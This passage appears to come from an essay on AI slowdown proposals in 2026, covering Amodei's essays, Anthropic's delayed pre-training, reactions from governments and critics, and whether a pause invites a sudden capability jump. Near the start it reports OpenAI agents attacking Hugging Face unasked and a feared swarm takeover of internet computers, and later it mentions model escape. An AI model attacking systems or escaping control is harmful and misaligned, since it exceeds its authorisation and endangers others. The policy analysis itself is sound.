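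Amodei cited a recent incident as a reason, besides the faster progress. A swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet.

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all expressed support, according to Alberto. This was close to what Grace had hoped for in 2022, when she guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would produce a decent slowdown. But agreeing with an essay commits a company to little. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk heavily qualified his support, saying that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new abilities from the public. A company that did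 only that could still use its best model to build the next one.

The governments that would have to act were less interested. Alberto reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". In Grace's game, a country should build AI regardless of what its rival does if the chance of disaster is low enough, and Trump was talking as if it were.

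There were smaller signs of cooperation. After Xi's state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation. A separate White House accord with AI companies recommended steps similar to Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators almost the same access as a company's employees. Such evaluators could help American companies trust one another's promises to slow down. But China would have little reason to rely on them, and neither government would learn from a hotline what the other is training.

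### What happened when Anthropic delayed a model

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but he also announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) says the company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its behaviour, and would wait longer if that work wasn't good enough by January. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and was moving over 100 more. It also began a trial of waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research to make the next one more capable.

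OpenAI paused some training in 2026 as well. These pauses show that a leading company can choose to delay a large training run despite competition. Amodei also said that no incident had forced Anthropic's delay, so the company was accepting a commercial cost as a precaution.

They are much weaker evidence that the field can slow down. At the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, the compute used in the largest runs rises by only about a fifth in six weeks. Anthropic continued its small-scale research during the delay, and its competitors kept working. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, notes that Google had released four new models since mid-October. It also quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" among American companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, Anthropic can't repeat the delay many times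 without falling behind, unless its competitors delay too.

Anthropic already had the computers and chose not to start, so its delay did not result from control over chips. The decision provides evidence about a company's willingness to delay, but almost none about whether a government could impose a limit on a company that didn't want one.

Amodei doesn't want governments to slow American companies by limiting their computing power either. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he would let an agency block the training or release of models that pass certain ability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors. He would keep controls on chips and rented computers for China.

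Scher and colleagues would also prefer limits on a model's abilities to limits on the compute used to train it, but say that nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training. Testing the model afterwards may be too late if the danger is that it escapes or someone steals it. An agency could then still stop a company from training an even larger model, so the two kinds of limit might work together.

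Some politicians thought Amodei's plan was too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Other critics objected to giving an agency so much power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that Amodei had not considered how to control the officials, and that large companies would write rules that kept newcomers out.

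### Whether a pause would lead to a sudden jump

Suppose governments agreed to halt large training runs for two years, but factories kept making chips and researchers kept improving methods. At recent rates, the world's AI computing power would grow about sixfold in that time and methods would improve at least ninefold. The first company to resume could then train a model with more than fifty times the effective computing power of the last one, using the same share of the world's chips. Without the halt, developers would have reached that level in several steps and could have studied the model at each one.

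Grace included a version of this argument among the reasons to think fast progress is safer. It holds that progress is smoother when developers use whatever they can as soon as they can. Smoother progress would make it harder for one developer to get far ahead, and would give people a more accurate idea of what AI can do, so they would make better decisions. She found this plausible but thought the opposite could also be true, and she knew of no analysis that settled the question.

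The argument is less damaging than it first appears. Even if chips and methods piled up at the full rate, the jump would take AI only to about where it would have been without the halt, and people would have had two more years to prepare. They would lose the experience of intermediate models, which could be serious if, as Amodei says, researchers learn most about safety by studying current models. But researchers could go on studying the models that existed when the halt began.

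Governments could also keep the stock of chips small. MIRI's draft agreement would let them limit chip production to replacements and modest growth, partly because a large stock would help a violating country build superintelligence before others could stop it. Scher and colleagues considered the more drastic option of dismantling existing chips and their supply chain, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it so that people could keep using existing models. This is a weak point in the plan, because demand for running these models gives companies a reason to buy chips that they could later use for training.

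Methods would probably accumulate more slowly than chips, because researchers need large experiments to find out which ideas work at scale. A halt that allowed small experiments, as Anthropic's delay did, would slow improvement in methods without stopping it. Governments could also lift the limit in stages, for instance by allowing runs three times as large every six months, so that developers couldn't use the whole stock at once. Enforcing each stage would require the same inspections as the halt.

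A related argument is that people can delay AI for only so long and should save that delay for when AI is more dangerous and safety research more productive. Amodei uses his comparison with bacteria to defend having waited until 2026. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce a dangerous system, and that waiting lets more chips spread and gives states time to build secret data centres. Waiting may therefore make a pause more useful but harder to enforce.
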